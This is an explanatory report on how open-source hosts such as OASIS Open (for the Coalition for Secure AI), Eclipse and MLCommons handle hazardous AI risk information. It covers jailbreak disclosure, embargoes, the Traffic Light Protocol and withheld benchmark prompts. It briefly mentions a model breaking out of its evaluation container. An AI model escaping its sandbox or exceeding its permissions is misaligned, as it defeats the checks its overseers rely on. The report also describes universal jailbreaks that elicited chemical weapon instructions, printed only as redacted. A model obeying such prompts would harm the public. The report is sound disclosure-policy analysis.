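# Open-source foundation transparency rules and hazardous frontier AI risk information

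## What open-source hosts require, and what makes risk information hazardous

An open-source host is a nonprofit organisation, such as the Linux Foundation, the Eclipse Foundation or OASIS Open, that gives collaborative technical projects a legal home, rules, staff and tools. Most of these projects produce software or open specifications, which are technical standards that anyone may read and implement. Companies have recently set up coalitions on AI security under such hosts too. The hosts expect projects to work in public, with open code repositories and archived mailing lists, which suits software but not some information about AI risk. A developer may want to warn its competitors about an unfixed flaw, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, or signs that a model can help build a weapon, and any of these could do damage if posted to a public mailing list.

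A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model ignore its safeguards. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, has found "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in several families of models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed one to the safety address of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), with screenshots of the model's answers that included redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, as part of a wider complaint about how hard it is to report such findings safely.

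A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several developers' models has few options for sharing it. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and stay silent unless the company consents. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed, and it is unclear whether either company's agreement would let the researcher warn a second developer. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Anthropic also has a channel that requires no such agreement and explicitly lets researchers tell other affected companies, but it covers only cyberattack jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5. Posting on social media would reach every developer at once, but it would also reach attackers.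 Barton-Cooper and Gleave both look for jailbreaks and want a new clearinghouse for them, so they are hardly neutral, but they quote the programmes' own terms.

A coalition where the affected developers already meet looks like an obvious alternative. Whether it could accept the report depends partly on its host.

### What a host does, and why it wants work in public

The Linux Foundation hosts about 850 projects and offers them legal, financial and staffing help, as well as infrastructure and events. In return, according to the foundation's *Host a project*, a project needs open, documented decision-making, open-source terms for its intellectual property, and sponsorship from at least one foundation member and five organisations. Trademarks and repository accounts should belong to the foundation. Authors keep their copyright, according to LF AI & Data, the foundation's branch for AI projects.

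Many of these rules exist to reassure competitors. Rival companies will put engineers on a shared project only if none of them can take it over or see the results early. The Eclipse Foundation's handbook for new projects (2026) therefore requires that direct competitors be able to take part on the same terms and that every change to the code become available to the community immediately. A company that moves a project to Eclipse cannot take it back, and if its engineers leave, others may continue the work.

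Working in public also lets outsiders read the minutes, see why one design was chosen, and find mistakes that the members missed. Anyone can reuse the result without asking. Public work has legal advantages under export-control and antitrust law, and practical ones, such as a searchable archive that saves maintainers from answering the same question for years.

However, the archive is close to permanent. Under the Open Source Initiative's *Policy on Public Communications and Archives* (2016), messages to its forums may stay public "for eternity", and confidentiality notices attached to them have no force. The Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, refuses most requests to edit its archive. Accidentally posting a password is not a good enough reason, partly because third parties keep their own copies. A working jailbreak sent to such a list would therefore remain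 public permanently.

### Where Eclipse and OpenSSF allow privacy

Hosts differ in how much they let projects keep private. OASIS Open has its own Open Project Rules, which govern the Coalition for Secure AI. The Eclipse Foundation is among the stricter hosts. According to its February 2026 blog post *Private Channels*, projects get no private mailing lists or other private channels, except for security issues "in quarantine" (flaws the project has not yet disclosed) and for the committees of working groups, the bodies through which member organisations steer an area of technology.

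The security exception is narrow and temporary. Under the Eclipse Foundation's security policy (2024), a project's security team can get a confidential channel on request, but only to discuss how to handle an undisclosed vulnerability. That discussion becomes public once the vulnerability does. The project's leadership decides when to disclose. Eclipse expects a resolution within three months, which the leadership and the foundation's own security team can together extend. *Vulnerabilities and Responsible Disclosure*, an older Eclipse Foundation post, set three months as an absolute limit. Although the deadline is now more flexible, every vulnerability must still eventually be made public, even if nobody has fixed it.

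That policy covers software that Eclipse develops or distributes. It would not cover a jailbreak of a commercial AI model unless an Eclipse project's own code were at fault. More fundamentally, a host that requires everything to be published eventually cannot accommodate information that will never be safe to publish.

OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is a Linux Foundation body with a working group on AI and machine-learning security. Its governing board, which oversees budget and legal structure, may meet in private, and so may the board's committees on matters such as marketing and public policy. All of OpenSSF's technical groups work in the open. Its technical advisory council generally meets in public, apart from special sessions, and lets any community member join the discussion. OpenSSF posts the council's minutes and recordings online, and its working groups are open to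 non-members. So the engineers at OpenSSF who would understand a jailbreak mostly work in public, while the people who can most easily meet in private handle money and policy.

### When publication helps attackers

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Falsehoods can also do harm, but Bostrom set them aside.

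Bostrom distinguished several forms of hazardous information. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous, and so can a bare idea. Hearing that a fission bomb is possible, for example, helps a capable engineer by showing that the effort can succeed. Drawing attention to dangerous options is a subtler hazard. An adversary has to search through an enormous number of ways to do harm, so pointing out the best ones helps even if every fact involved is already public. In the case of jailbreaks, the exact prompt is data, and the general trick behind it is an idea.

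A public ranking of weak models can help attackers. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave runs, tested the safeguards of four leading models and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and in one area jailbreaking Grok cost $24. Attackers can use these figures to choose a target, but the developers of Gemini and Grok can also use them to see where their safeguards need work, and their customers can learn which models are vulnerable.

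Secrecy can also draw attention to information. As Bostrom pointed out, an adversary who notices an attempt to hide something may conclude that it is worth having. Bostrom's paper catalogues harms, though, and does not try to weigh them against the benefits of publishing.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people trying to stop them. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a good defence exists, how many people would work on it, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere.

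Software flaws do well on this test. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Other fields do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only thorough remedy was to replace the locks. Vaccines don't work well against some viruses, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better protection against a nuclear attack.

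Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argued that publishing AI research with potential for misuse would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Many AI attacks exploit social habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

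Shevlane and Dafoe were arguing against a view popular among AI researchers at the time. After OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University built and released a copy to show that withholding it was futile. Others argued that defenders needed such models so they could study them. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that some states could probably build their own models, but that most wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, because everyone can use it, and said a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. This is a good reply to the students, but it does not settle whether withholding is in fact futile. Shevlane and Dafoe chose to count only the effects on deliberate misuse, and acknowledged that the other benefits of open science could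 outweigh a loss of security.

### How long the hazard lasts

Whether a hazard is temporary matters a great deal when a coalition decides what to share. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or in an AI system that an attacker can exploit. Once users have installed a fix, most of the hazard is gone, and a public description of the flaw helps other engineers avoid the same mistake.

Whether jailbreaks behave like this is disputed. Google has said that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, a jailbreak could still work after three months of secrecy. A developer's ability to fix a jailbreak also depends on how people get the model. If the model runs on the developer's own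 servers, the developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once, but it can't update copies people have already downloaded.

Misuse and threat intelligence is information about who is attacking and how. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A list of the accounts and prompts behind such activity would be very useful to other developers, but publishing it would tip off the people using them. Attackers change their accounts and wording, so after some weeks or months the list is no longer hazardous but has also lost most of its value. Sharing this information through a slow channel is therefore nearly as bad as not sharing it.

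Knowledge of dangerous capabilities is the hard case. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to give substantial help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If testers find that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but the guidance remains correct and may stay hazardous indefinitely. If no vaccine or treatment exists, publishing the guidance also gives defenders little they can use. Stating only that the model has the capability is much safer than publishing a transcript, and governments have good reason to want that statement. But by Bostrom's reasoning, an adversary could learn even from the statement that an attempt would be worthwhile.

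A single report can contain some information that becomes less dangerous after a fix and some that does not. In Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI, the jailbreak would have become much less dangerous once the company blocked it, but the full weapon instructions behind the redacted screenshots would have stayed just as dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to reflect this difference by covering full prompts and harmful outputs, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

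### Embargoes, coordinated disclosure and sharing labels

Security engineers have well-tried routines for keeping a vulnerability secret while they prepare a fix. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Best Practices Related to Embargoes*, it can last a few hours if the fix is easy, or sometimes years for a complex hardware flaw. In 2023 and 2024, similar flaws turned up in several programs that implement HTTP/2, a protocol for transferring web pages. In such cases, the affected projects agree on a release date, write their fixes in private copies of the code, and avoid hinting at the problem even in the notes that accompany a change. During an embargo, Eclipse suspends its rule that every change be public immediately.

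Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the larger process around the embargo, in which someone reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and the parties publish it later by agreement. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988 and published a standard manual for the process, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). CERT/CC argues that announcing a problem without a remedy can give attackers an advantage until one arrives. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though developers can still choose not to engage with it.

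The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) has four labels that govern how far a recipient may pass information on. The person who supplies the information picks the label. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, defines the labels in its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know; TLP:AMBER+STRICT leaves out the clients |
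| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but never through a public channel |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

If an engineer describes an unfixed flaw at a meeting under TLP:RED, nobody present may repeat it outside the room, even to a manager. A public mailing list can carry only TLP:CLEAR material, since even TLP:GREEN rules out public channels. The labels have no expiry date, so a source who wants the restrictions to end on a set date must also agree on an embargo.

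Five questions show how any arrangement for sharing AI risk information, public or closed, handles the hazardous part:

- Who can read the information?
- For how long do they withhold it from everyone else?
- Who decides when to release it?
- Which kinds of information does the arrangement cover: vulnerabilities, misuse and threat intelligence, or dangerous capabilities?
- What evidence is there that anyone has used it?

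## The Coalition for Secure AI under OASIS Open's rules

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that writes guidance on protecting AI systems from attack. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so a researcher with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models might reasonably consider reporting it there. CoSAI's host, OASIS Open, is a nonprofit standards body whose projects must do nearly all their work in public.

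### Who runs CoSAI and what it publishes

Google led the effort to set up CoSAI. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, by Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024), describes about a year of work before the launch at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2024. CoSAI's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI, an OASIS Open Project* (2024) lists Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as the premier sponsors at launch. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz were ordinary sponsors.

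CoSAI had more than 45 partner organisations after its first year, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025). Meta became a premier sponsor in February 2026, when OASIS Open (2026) also listed Snyk and Zscaler in that tier. By late November, CoSAI's *Leadership Team* no longer listed those two as premier sponsors. The remaining premier sponsors were EY, Google, Humana, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, PayPal and Trend Micro. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI hold ordinary seats, as do Huawei, Red Hat, several universities and many AI security start-ups.

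Each sponsor appoints one voting member of the Project Governing Board, which approves CoSAI's official publications. A Technical Steering Committee advises the board and oversees the technical work. In July 2026 CoSAI's GitHub page listed David LaBianca of Google and Omar Santos of Cisco as co-chairs of the board. It listed J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs of the technical committee. The November list shows only Santos as a co-chair of the board and has Amanda Walker in Google's seat, so LaBianca has probably stepped down. Santos also sits on the board of OASIS Open.

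CoSAI's four workstreams cover the AI supply chain (where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it), preparing defenders for AI-enabled attacks, risk governance, and the secure design of agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Anyone can contribute without paying. The table combines the publications listed in CoSAI's review of its second year (CoSAI, 2026) with later ones from its blog.

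| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | *Signing ML Artifacts* | Signatures that reveal tampering with a model |
| October 2025 | *AI Incident Response Framework* | What to do when someone attacks an AI system |
| January 2026 | *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* | Threats to a standard that connects models to outside tools and data |
| March 2026 | *The Future of Agentic Security* | Groups of agents already at work inside companies |
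| April 2026 | *Agentic Identity and Access Management* | Establishing which agent is acting and for whom |
| May 2026 | *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* | Which company answers for which failure |
| September 2026 | *Zero Trust for AI Systems* | Treating the AI system itself as a possible insider threat |
| September 2026 | *MCP Security, Version 2.0* | A version of the January work that companies can audit against |
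| October 2026 | *Artifact Integrity Maturity Model* | How much assurance a supply chain needs |

### What the Open Project Rules make public

CoSAI is an "Open Project", a type of project that OASIS governs through OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2022). The version that the OASIS board approved in June 2022 appears to be the latest. Any change would apply to existing projects too, so the board could loosen or tighten CoSAI's obligations without CoSAI's consent. Four of the rules determine what a project can keep confidential:

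- Rule 9.1 covers where work happens. Contributions, comments, decisions and records of discussions must be on tools that OASIS has designated or authorised, and "All Project Tools shall be publicly visible". Mailing lists and threaded discussions go into a public archive. A project may not conduct official business or technical discussions, or store documents, on any other system.
- Rule 7.2 concerns maintainers, the people who edit a project's repositories. They may reject a contribution or mark it as out of date, but no contributed information may disappear from a repository.
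- Rule 9.2 extends the ban on deletion to everyone, and OASIS promises permanent free access to whatever people contribute. The one relevant exception is material that the law requires OASIS to remove from publication.
- Rule 10.2 deals with meetings of the governing board and technical committee. They should be open to as many contributors as is practical, and a note of the outcomes must go somewhere public. If a meeting shuts out a board member or contributor, there is a right of appeal to OASIS.

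Without Rule 9.1, the members could keep an empty public mailing list and do the real work in a private chat group. The rule binds the project but not the companies in it, so members may still use private channels for other work. For example, an engineer at Google may telephone an engineer at Anthropic about a jailbreak, as long as the call isn't CoSAI business.

Meetings are less exposed than mailing lists, because minutes need not repeat what people said. OASIS Open's *OASIS Committee Operations Process* (2024), which sets general rules for all OASIS committees, requires only that minutes record attendance and any actions taken. A member could therefore describe a flaw aloud without putting the details on record. But anyone who signs a contributor agreement can become a contributor, and the rules don't require contributors who attend to keep what they hear confidential. OpenSSF's governing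 board, by contrast, can meet in private.

The Committee Operations Process contains no confidentiality exception of its own. Under it, committee email stays in a public archive for as long as OASIS exists as a corporation. The contributor agreements do not appear to offer a way to keep material confidential either. As the Open Project Rules describe them, they cover copyright licences and patents and exist so that anyone can reuse contributions. CoSAI releases documentation and data under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone copy, adapt and redistribute material if they give credit. This would include a jailbreak prompt submitted as data.

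OASIS Open's handbook for Open Projects says that teams on GitHub, where CoSAI keeps its repositories, may request private discussions "if needed", although OASIS expects projects to do business in public view. This is hard to reconcile with rule 9.1, which presumably prevails because the handbook only supplements the rules. In any case, the handbook's guidance is a single sentence, with no criteria for granting a request, no time limit, and no indication of whether the discussion later becomes public. Few companies would want to rely on it when sharing a serious jailbreak.

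### Reporting a jailbreak to CoSAI

A researcher might find a prompt that makes models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI give instructions for a chemical weapon. All four companies have seats on CoSAI's board. SpaceXAI, which sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply, is not listed as a member, so CoSAI would not have solved that case even if it could keep reports perfectly confidential.

The quickest way to alert all four is to open an issue, GitHub's term for a public report or question, in one of CoSAI's repositories. This requires a GitHub account but no signed agreement, and anyone can read the issue without logging in. The developers can start work on a fix within minutes, but until they finish, everyone else who reads the issue has a working prompt.

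An hour later a maintainer notices the mistake. The maintainer can reply, close the issue or mark the material as deprecated, but rules 7.2 and 9.2 forbid deleting it, and neither has an exception for dangerous content. OASIS could take the text down if a court ordered it to. Courts in some countries might order this for full weapon instructions, but probably not for a jailbreak prompt, which may be only an odd piece of role-play. Removal also wouldn't affect copies that readers had already downloaded.

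If the researcher emails CoSAI's mailing list instead, the outcome is much the same, because anyone may subscribe and the archive is public. Raising the matter at a meeting keeps the prompt out of the written record but reveals it to everyone on the call.

OASIS has a private address for security reports, but OASIS Open's *OASIS Vulnerability Handling & Disclosure Process* (2023) limits it to flaws in OASIS's own website, standards, code and project output. Anything the document does not name is out of scope. Commercial products are also excluded, even when they implement an OASIS standard, and anyone who finds a flaw in one should contact its maker. A jailbreak of four companies' models is almost certainly out of scope, so the researcher would still have to approach each developer separately.

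Another problem is that anyone who sends a report to that address grants OASIS and all its members a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use, modify and distribute it. The licence makes sense for a report of a flaw in a shared standard, since the members will want to build the fix into their products, but it is a strange condition for a report of a working jailbreak.

Under the process, finders should use a project's own security policy if one exists, with the OASIS-wide route as a backup. CoSAI could not use such a policy to exempt jailbreaks from rule 9.1 on its own authority, because the Committee Operations Process bars committees from adopting rules that conflict with policies the OASIS board has approved.

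### The embargo for OASIS's own flaws

If the flaw were instead in something CoSAI had published, such as code that let an attacker take over an agent, OASIS Open's *OASIS Vulnerability Handling & Disclosure Policy* (2023) would temporarily suspend the transparency rules.

Whoever receives the report must acknowledge it within 72 hours and keep the details off public channels. The governing board, as the "responsible party", can then meet in closed session. OASIS staff must be invited, and minutes are taken but need not be published. If the board agrees the flaw is real, it appoints a response team. Unless the problem is minor, OASIS gives the team a private workspace and, if necessary, private copies of the code. Outside experts may join if they sign the OASIS membership agreement, which is free. The board decides when to warn companies that use the affected work, and it can let them install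 a fix before the flaw is made public.

OASIS staff publish information about the flaw within 90 days unless the executive director, the OASIS board or an outside legal authority instructs them not to. The executive director and the board can also order earlier publication if they think secrecy has become too risky. The policy doesn't limit how long an instruction not to publish can last, so on paper OASIS could keep a flaw secret forever. The Eclipse Foundation's policy is stricter, because it requires every vulnerability to become public eventually.

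Finders have a separate deadline and must stay silent for 45 days or until OASIS declares the flaw resolved. If OASIS has not offered a timetable after 45 days, they may publish. This protects them from being ignored, but a slow response could end the secrecy well before day 90.

The confidential group would be large, because the governing board represents more than 40 organisations, including direct competitors and companies based in the United States and China. Security engineers would normally share an unfixed flaw with far fewer people. The policy lets the smaller response team keep its workspace from the rest of the board only when giving the board access would expose the contents to the public. It also warns team members that any of their records could become public in future.

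Still, OASIS already has most of what it would need to handle a jailbreak report: a private address, closed meetings, an embargo, and someone with the power to prevent publication. It offers these only for its own work, a limit the OASIS board approved and could presumably change while keeping ordinary project work public. Accepting jailbreak reports privately would be a bigger commitment, though, because OASIS would be holding hazardous information about products it does not control.

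### What the charter leaves out

Even with a private channel, CoSAI might have to reject the jailbreak as off-topic. Its charter covers the security of building, deploying and running AI systems. The examples include model theft, training data poisoning (slipping in bad examples to corrupt what a model learns), prompt injection (feeding a model malicious instructions), and attacks that extract private information from a model. The charter also lists "scaled abuse prevention" but does not explain the term.

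The charter then excludes misinformation, hallucinations, hateful content, bias, the generation of malware and phishing messages, and other topics in "content safety". Roughly, CoSAI covers attacks on AI systems but not harmful output from them. A jailbreak can involve both. The prompt is a malicious input, much like a prompt injection, but any chemical weapon instructions it elicits are harmful content. CoSAI could plausibly discuss why a type of prompt defeats safeguards, but a report that a model gives useful weapons advice would be hard to fit within the charter's scope.

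The treatment of cyberattacks is awkward too. Malware generation is out of scope, yet the charter's tasks for the defenders workstream include planning for the "offensive cybersecurity capabilities of current and potential AI models". These are consistent if CoSAI helps companies withstand AI-written malware but does not work on stopping models from writing it. However, CoSAI's FAQ lists recommendations for preventing abuse of public language models among the workstream's planned output, which blurs this distinction. The governance workstream's list includes responsible scaling policies, which are usually commitments by AI developers to strengthen safeguards as their models become more capable.

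Under Rule 5.6, the governing board may amend the binding scope of a charter only to remove an ambiguity or to narrow it, and only by a special majority. The board could perhaps "clarify" that jailbreaks count as malicious inputs, but it could not add malware generation, which the charter names as out of scope. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because the scope formally limits only what a project can approve as a step toward an official standard, and guidance papers need not go through that process. Still, the board can add new planned deliverables only if they are within scope.

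The rules would also allow CoSAI's members to found a sister project on content safety. One or more sponsors who can pay the minimum dues, with at least one named contributor, may propose a new Open Project with a different charter. The new project's mailing list would be just as public as CoSAI's.

Neither the charter nor Google's announcement gives a reason for the exclusion, so they do not show whether the host's openness caused it. OASIS did not require it, since the handbook sets "no subject-matter limitations" and lets those who propose a project choose its agenda.

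The excluded topics also correspond poorly to the topics that are dangerous to discuss. CoSAI excludes bias and hallucinations, which companies can discuss in public with little risk, but includes model theft, even though thieves could exploit an unfixed weakness in the systems that guard a leading model. If the founders had been removing topics too sensitive for a public archive, they would probably have started with model theft. The division looks more like the ordinary one between a company's security department and the teams that decide what its chatbot may say. Many of CoSAI's board members come from security departments.

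The larger developers also had another group to work through. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of the most advanced models, in 2023. All four were founding sponsors of CoSAI a year later, and Amazon and Meta now belong to both groups. The charter lists the Forum among the organisations with which CoSAI hopes to collaborate to avoid duplicating work. The Forum's members agreed on a closed channel for sensitive information only after the charter, so the channel cannot explain the original choice, but it helps explain why the companies have had little reason to revisit it.

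On the available evidence, the founders chose the exclusion, and OASIS's rules then made it difficult to reverse. The best counterargument is that the founders knew the rules when they chose OASIS, and a group that intended to exchange jailbreaks would hardly have picked a host with a permanent public archive. But this suggests that they settled the agenda before they chose the host.

Openness more directly limits what developers can share on topics within CoSAI's scope. If a developer discovers an unfixed way to steal models from a widely used cloud service, it cannot tell CoSAI without also revealing the method to potential thieves. It will tell the cloud provider privately and share the lesson with CoSAI later, if at all.

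### How hazardous the publications are

CoSAI's publications are what one would expect from a group that receives its information late. *Signing ML Artifacts* helps companies detect tampering. A developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a model, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the file still matches. OASIS Open announced the paper together with the incident response framework in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). The paper almost entirely benefits defenders, since attackers who read it learn mainly that their changes are more likely to be noticed.

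The work on the Model Context Protocol is a little more useful to an attacker. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, helped present it at the RSAC security conference in 2026. It lists nearly forty threats in twelve categories, along with controls against them. The list could save an attacker some searching, which is the subtler hazard on Bostrom's list. But there is a good case for publishing it, because a great many companies use the protocol and each has to secure its own systems. A private warning to a few AI developers would not reach them.

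The defenders workstream's September 2026 paper, *Zero Trust for AI Systems*, is about defence, although one would expect this workstream to hold the most sensitive material because its subject is what AI can do for attackers. Zero trust is an established security approach in which a system checks every request and never assumes that a user or program inside the network is safe. CoSAI applies it to AI by arguing that a model should not decide its own permissions. If a separate system controls access to a company's payments, for example, a jailbroken agent still cannot send money without permission. The same measure would not stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, because there the harm lies in the answer itself.

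A CoSAI blog post from August 2026 shows how evidence of a dangerous capability reaches the coalition. The post argues for stronger sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run untrusted software, and opens with an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model broke out of its container during an evaluation. The researcher found out from an unexpected email. Other developers would want to hear about a near miss like this, but CoSAI took it from a footnote in the system card, the safety document that Anthropic had published four months earlier, after Anthropic had already decided what to make public.

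These publications are low-hazard by Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, because they offer defences that many organisations can adopt and give a skilled attacker little that would be hard to find elsewhere. Publishing such material is reasonable for a public coalition, but it means defenders will not learn of a new offensive capability from CoSAI before the developer announces it.

### STIX and TAXII

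OASIS has a longer record with another kind of sensitive information, intelligence about cyberattacks. One of its technical committees maintains two open specifications for sharing this intelligence. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a standard format for describing attacks and attackers, and Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information (TAXII) is a protocol for sending those descriptions between computers. The committee works in public, like other OASIS committees, but the information that companies exchange using its specifications often stays private.

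Suppose a bank discovers that criminals are controlling infected computers from a web address. An analyst writes a STIX record called an indicator, which contains the address in a form that security software can match against network traffic. The record gives the date the indicator becomes valid and can include an expiry date. The analyst can link it to records describing the malware and the group suspected of using it, and attach a Traffic Light Protocol label.

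The bank then puts the record on a TAXII server, which might belong to an association of banks. The server checks who is connecting and shows each member only the collections that member may read. Other banks' software downloads the indicator and blocks the address, perhaps within minutes. OASIS never receives the record, and the criminals can read both specifications in full without learning that the bank has found them.

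This works because the format and the contents have different audiences. Software makers need to see the format and benefit from debating it in public, since a mistake could stop two products from exchanging data. They can do this with invented addresses. The specifications cannot enforce secrecy, though, because a TLP:RED label is only an instruction, which a careless or dishonest recipient can ignore.

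CoSAI could do something similar for AI. A public format for jailbreak reports might have fields for the models affected, the type of harm, the severity and whether each developer has a fix. The prompt could go in a separate field that only some recipients could open. Contributors could test the format on harmless examples. The charter would be less of an obstacle to a format for prompt injections than to one for chemical weapons jailbreaks, although the fields would be nearly identical. Developers would still need somebody outside CoSAI to run the server, decide who may log in, and write the confidentiality agreement.

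## The AI Alliance, MLCommons and safety tests with withheld prompts

The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops standard tests for AI systems, measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. The hazard definitions, the testing software and a sample of the prompts are public, but MLCommons withholds the 12,000 prompts that count towards a grade. MLCommons also has ties to the AI Alliance, a larger coalition that promotes open-source AI.

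### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations, including the Linux Foundation, Hugging Face, NASA and MLCommons. In *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, Weiss (2023) presented the Alliance as a challenge to the dominant AI companies. The Alliance's published founding list does not include Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

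The AI Alliance (2025) reports that by June 2025 it had more than 180 member organisations and had incorporated as two American nonprofits, a charity for research and education and an industry association for technology and advocacy. It hosts its core projects in its own GitHub organisation. Only organisations can be members, but anyone may join a working group or contribute code.

When it launched, the Alliance planned to develop safety benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools. It has a Trust and Safety working group, and the charity is responsible for safety research. Neither the launch announcement nor the 2025 one specifies which hazards this work covers or mentions a confidential channel or restricted dataset. A catalogue of tools for anyone to use has little need for either.

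The documented links to MLCommons are modest. David Kanter, then its executive director, said at the launch that MLCommons looked forward to working with the Alliance on performance and safety. In 2025 the Alliance named Kanter's successor, Rebecca Weiss, to the charity's board. These links don't show that the Alliance helps run AILuminate or has access to its hidden prompts. MLCommons' partner on the benchmark is the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean nonprofit.

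### How AILuminate works

MLCommons began in 2020 and grew out of a project that compared the speed of AI systems. Its AI Risk and Reliability working group, which developed AILuminate, is open to all and meets for half an hour every Monday. People from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. The group made design decisions by consensus, according to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced version 1.0. MLCommons contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

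Version 1.0 covers twelve hazards:

- The physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- The nonphysical ones are nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy and intellectual property.
- Sexual content and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, are "contextual" hazards, which may be acceptable in some products.

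Three outside suppliers wrote most of the prompts. Some imitate a user who bluntly asks for something harmful. Others imitate one who knows a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can rehearse on the practice set, and the official set produces the grade. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the test:

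| Test | Prompts | Access to the prompts | Who marks the answers | Can results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone, under an open licence | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | On request, under MLCommons' licence | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Under MLCommons' licence | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

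The same page calls the demo prompts a sample of the official test, but the paper says they come from the practice set. The paper's account is more plausible, because otherwise MLCommons would have published a tenth of its secret test.

In an official test, an open-source program called ModelBench sends the prompts to the chatbot one at a time and collects the answers. It passes them to the evaluator, a group of AI models that jointly decide whether each answer breaks the published rules. People check a small share of these decisions. ModelBench then calculates the percentage of harmful answers and compares it with a reference score based on the two safest small models with openly available weights.

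If the reference system gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts, a chatbot at 0.8% would earn "Very Good", one at 2% "Good" and one at 7% "Poor". "Excellent" requires a rate of 0.1% or less, which is at most 12 harmful answers to the 12,000 official prompts. No system had earned that rating when MLCommons released the first results of a related jailbreak test.

MLCommons publishes an overall grade for each chatbot and a separate one for each hazard. A company may advertise its overall grade if it states the version and the date it retrieved the result. If the chatbot's safety features are changed afterwards, it becomes an untested system. A developer that breaks the testing rules can be permanently banned. Since version 1.0, the benchmark has expanded to French and Chinese. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports a total of 59,624 prompts and 109 models across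 the safety and jailbreak tests.

### Who sees the hidden prompts

MLCommons owns the official prompts and does not publish them. The suppliers know what they wrote, but their contracts forbid them to license it to anyone else. MLCommons may later release prompts under a public licence, but it has no obligation or deadline to do so. It also holds a reserve of prompts that it can rotate into the official set. *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (MLCommons, 2026) sets out an approach that bases the timing of refreshes on measurements of how well the prompts still work, so the period of secrecy has no fixed length.

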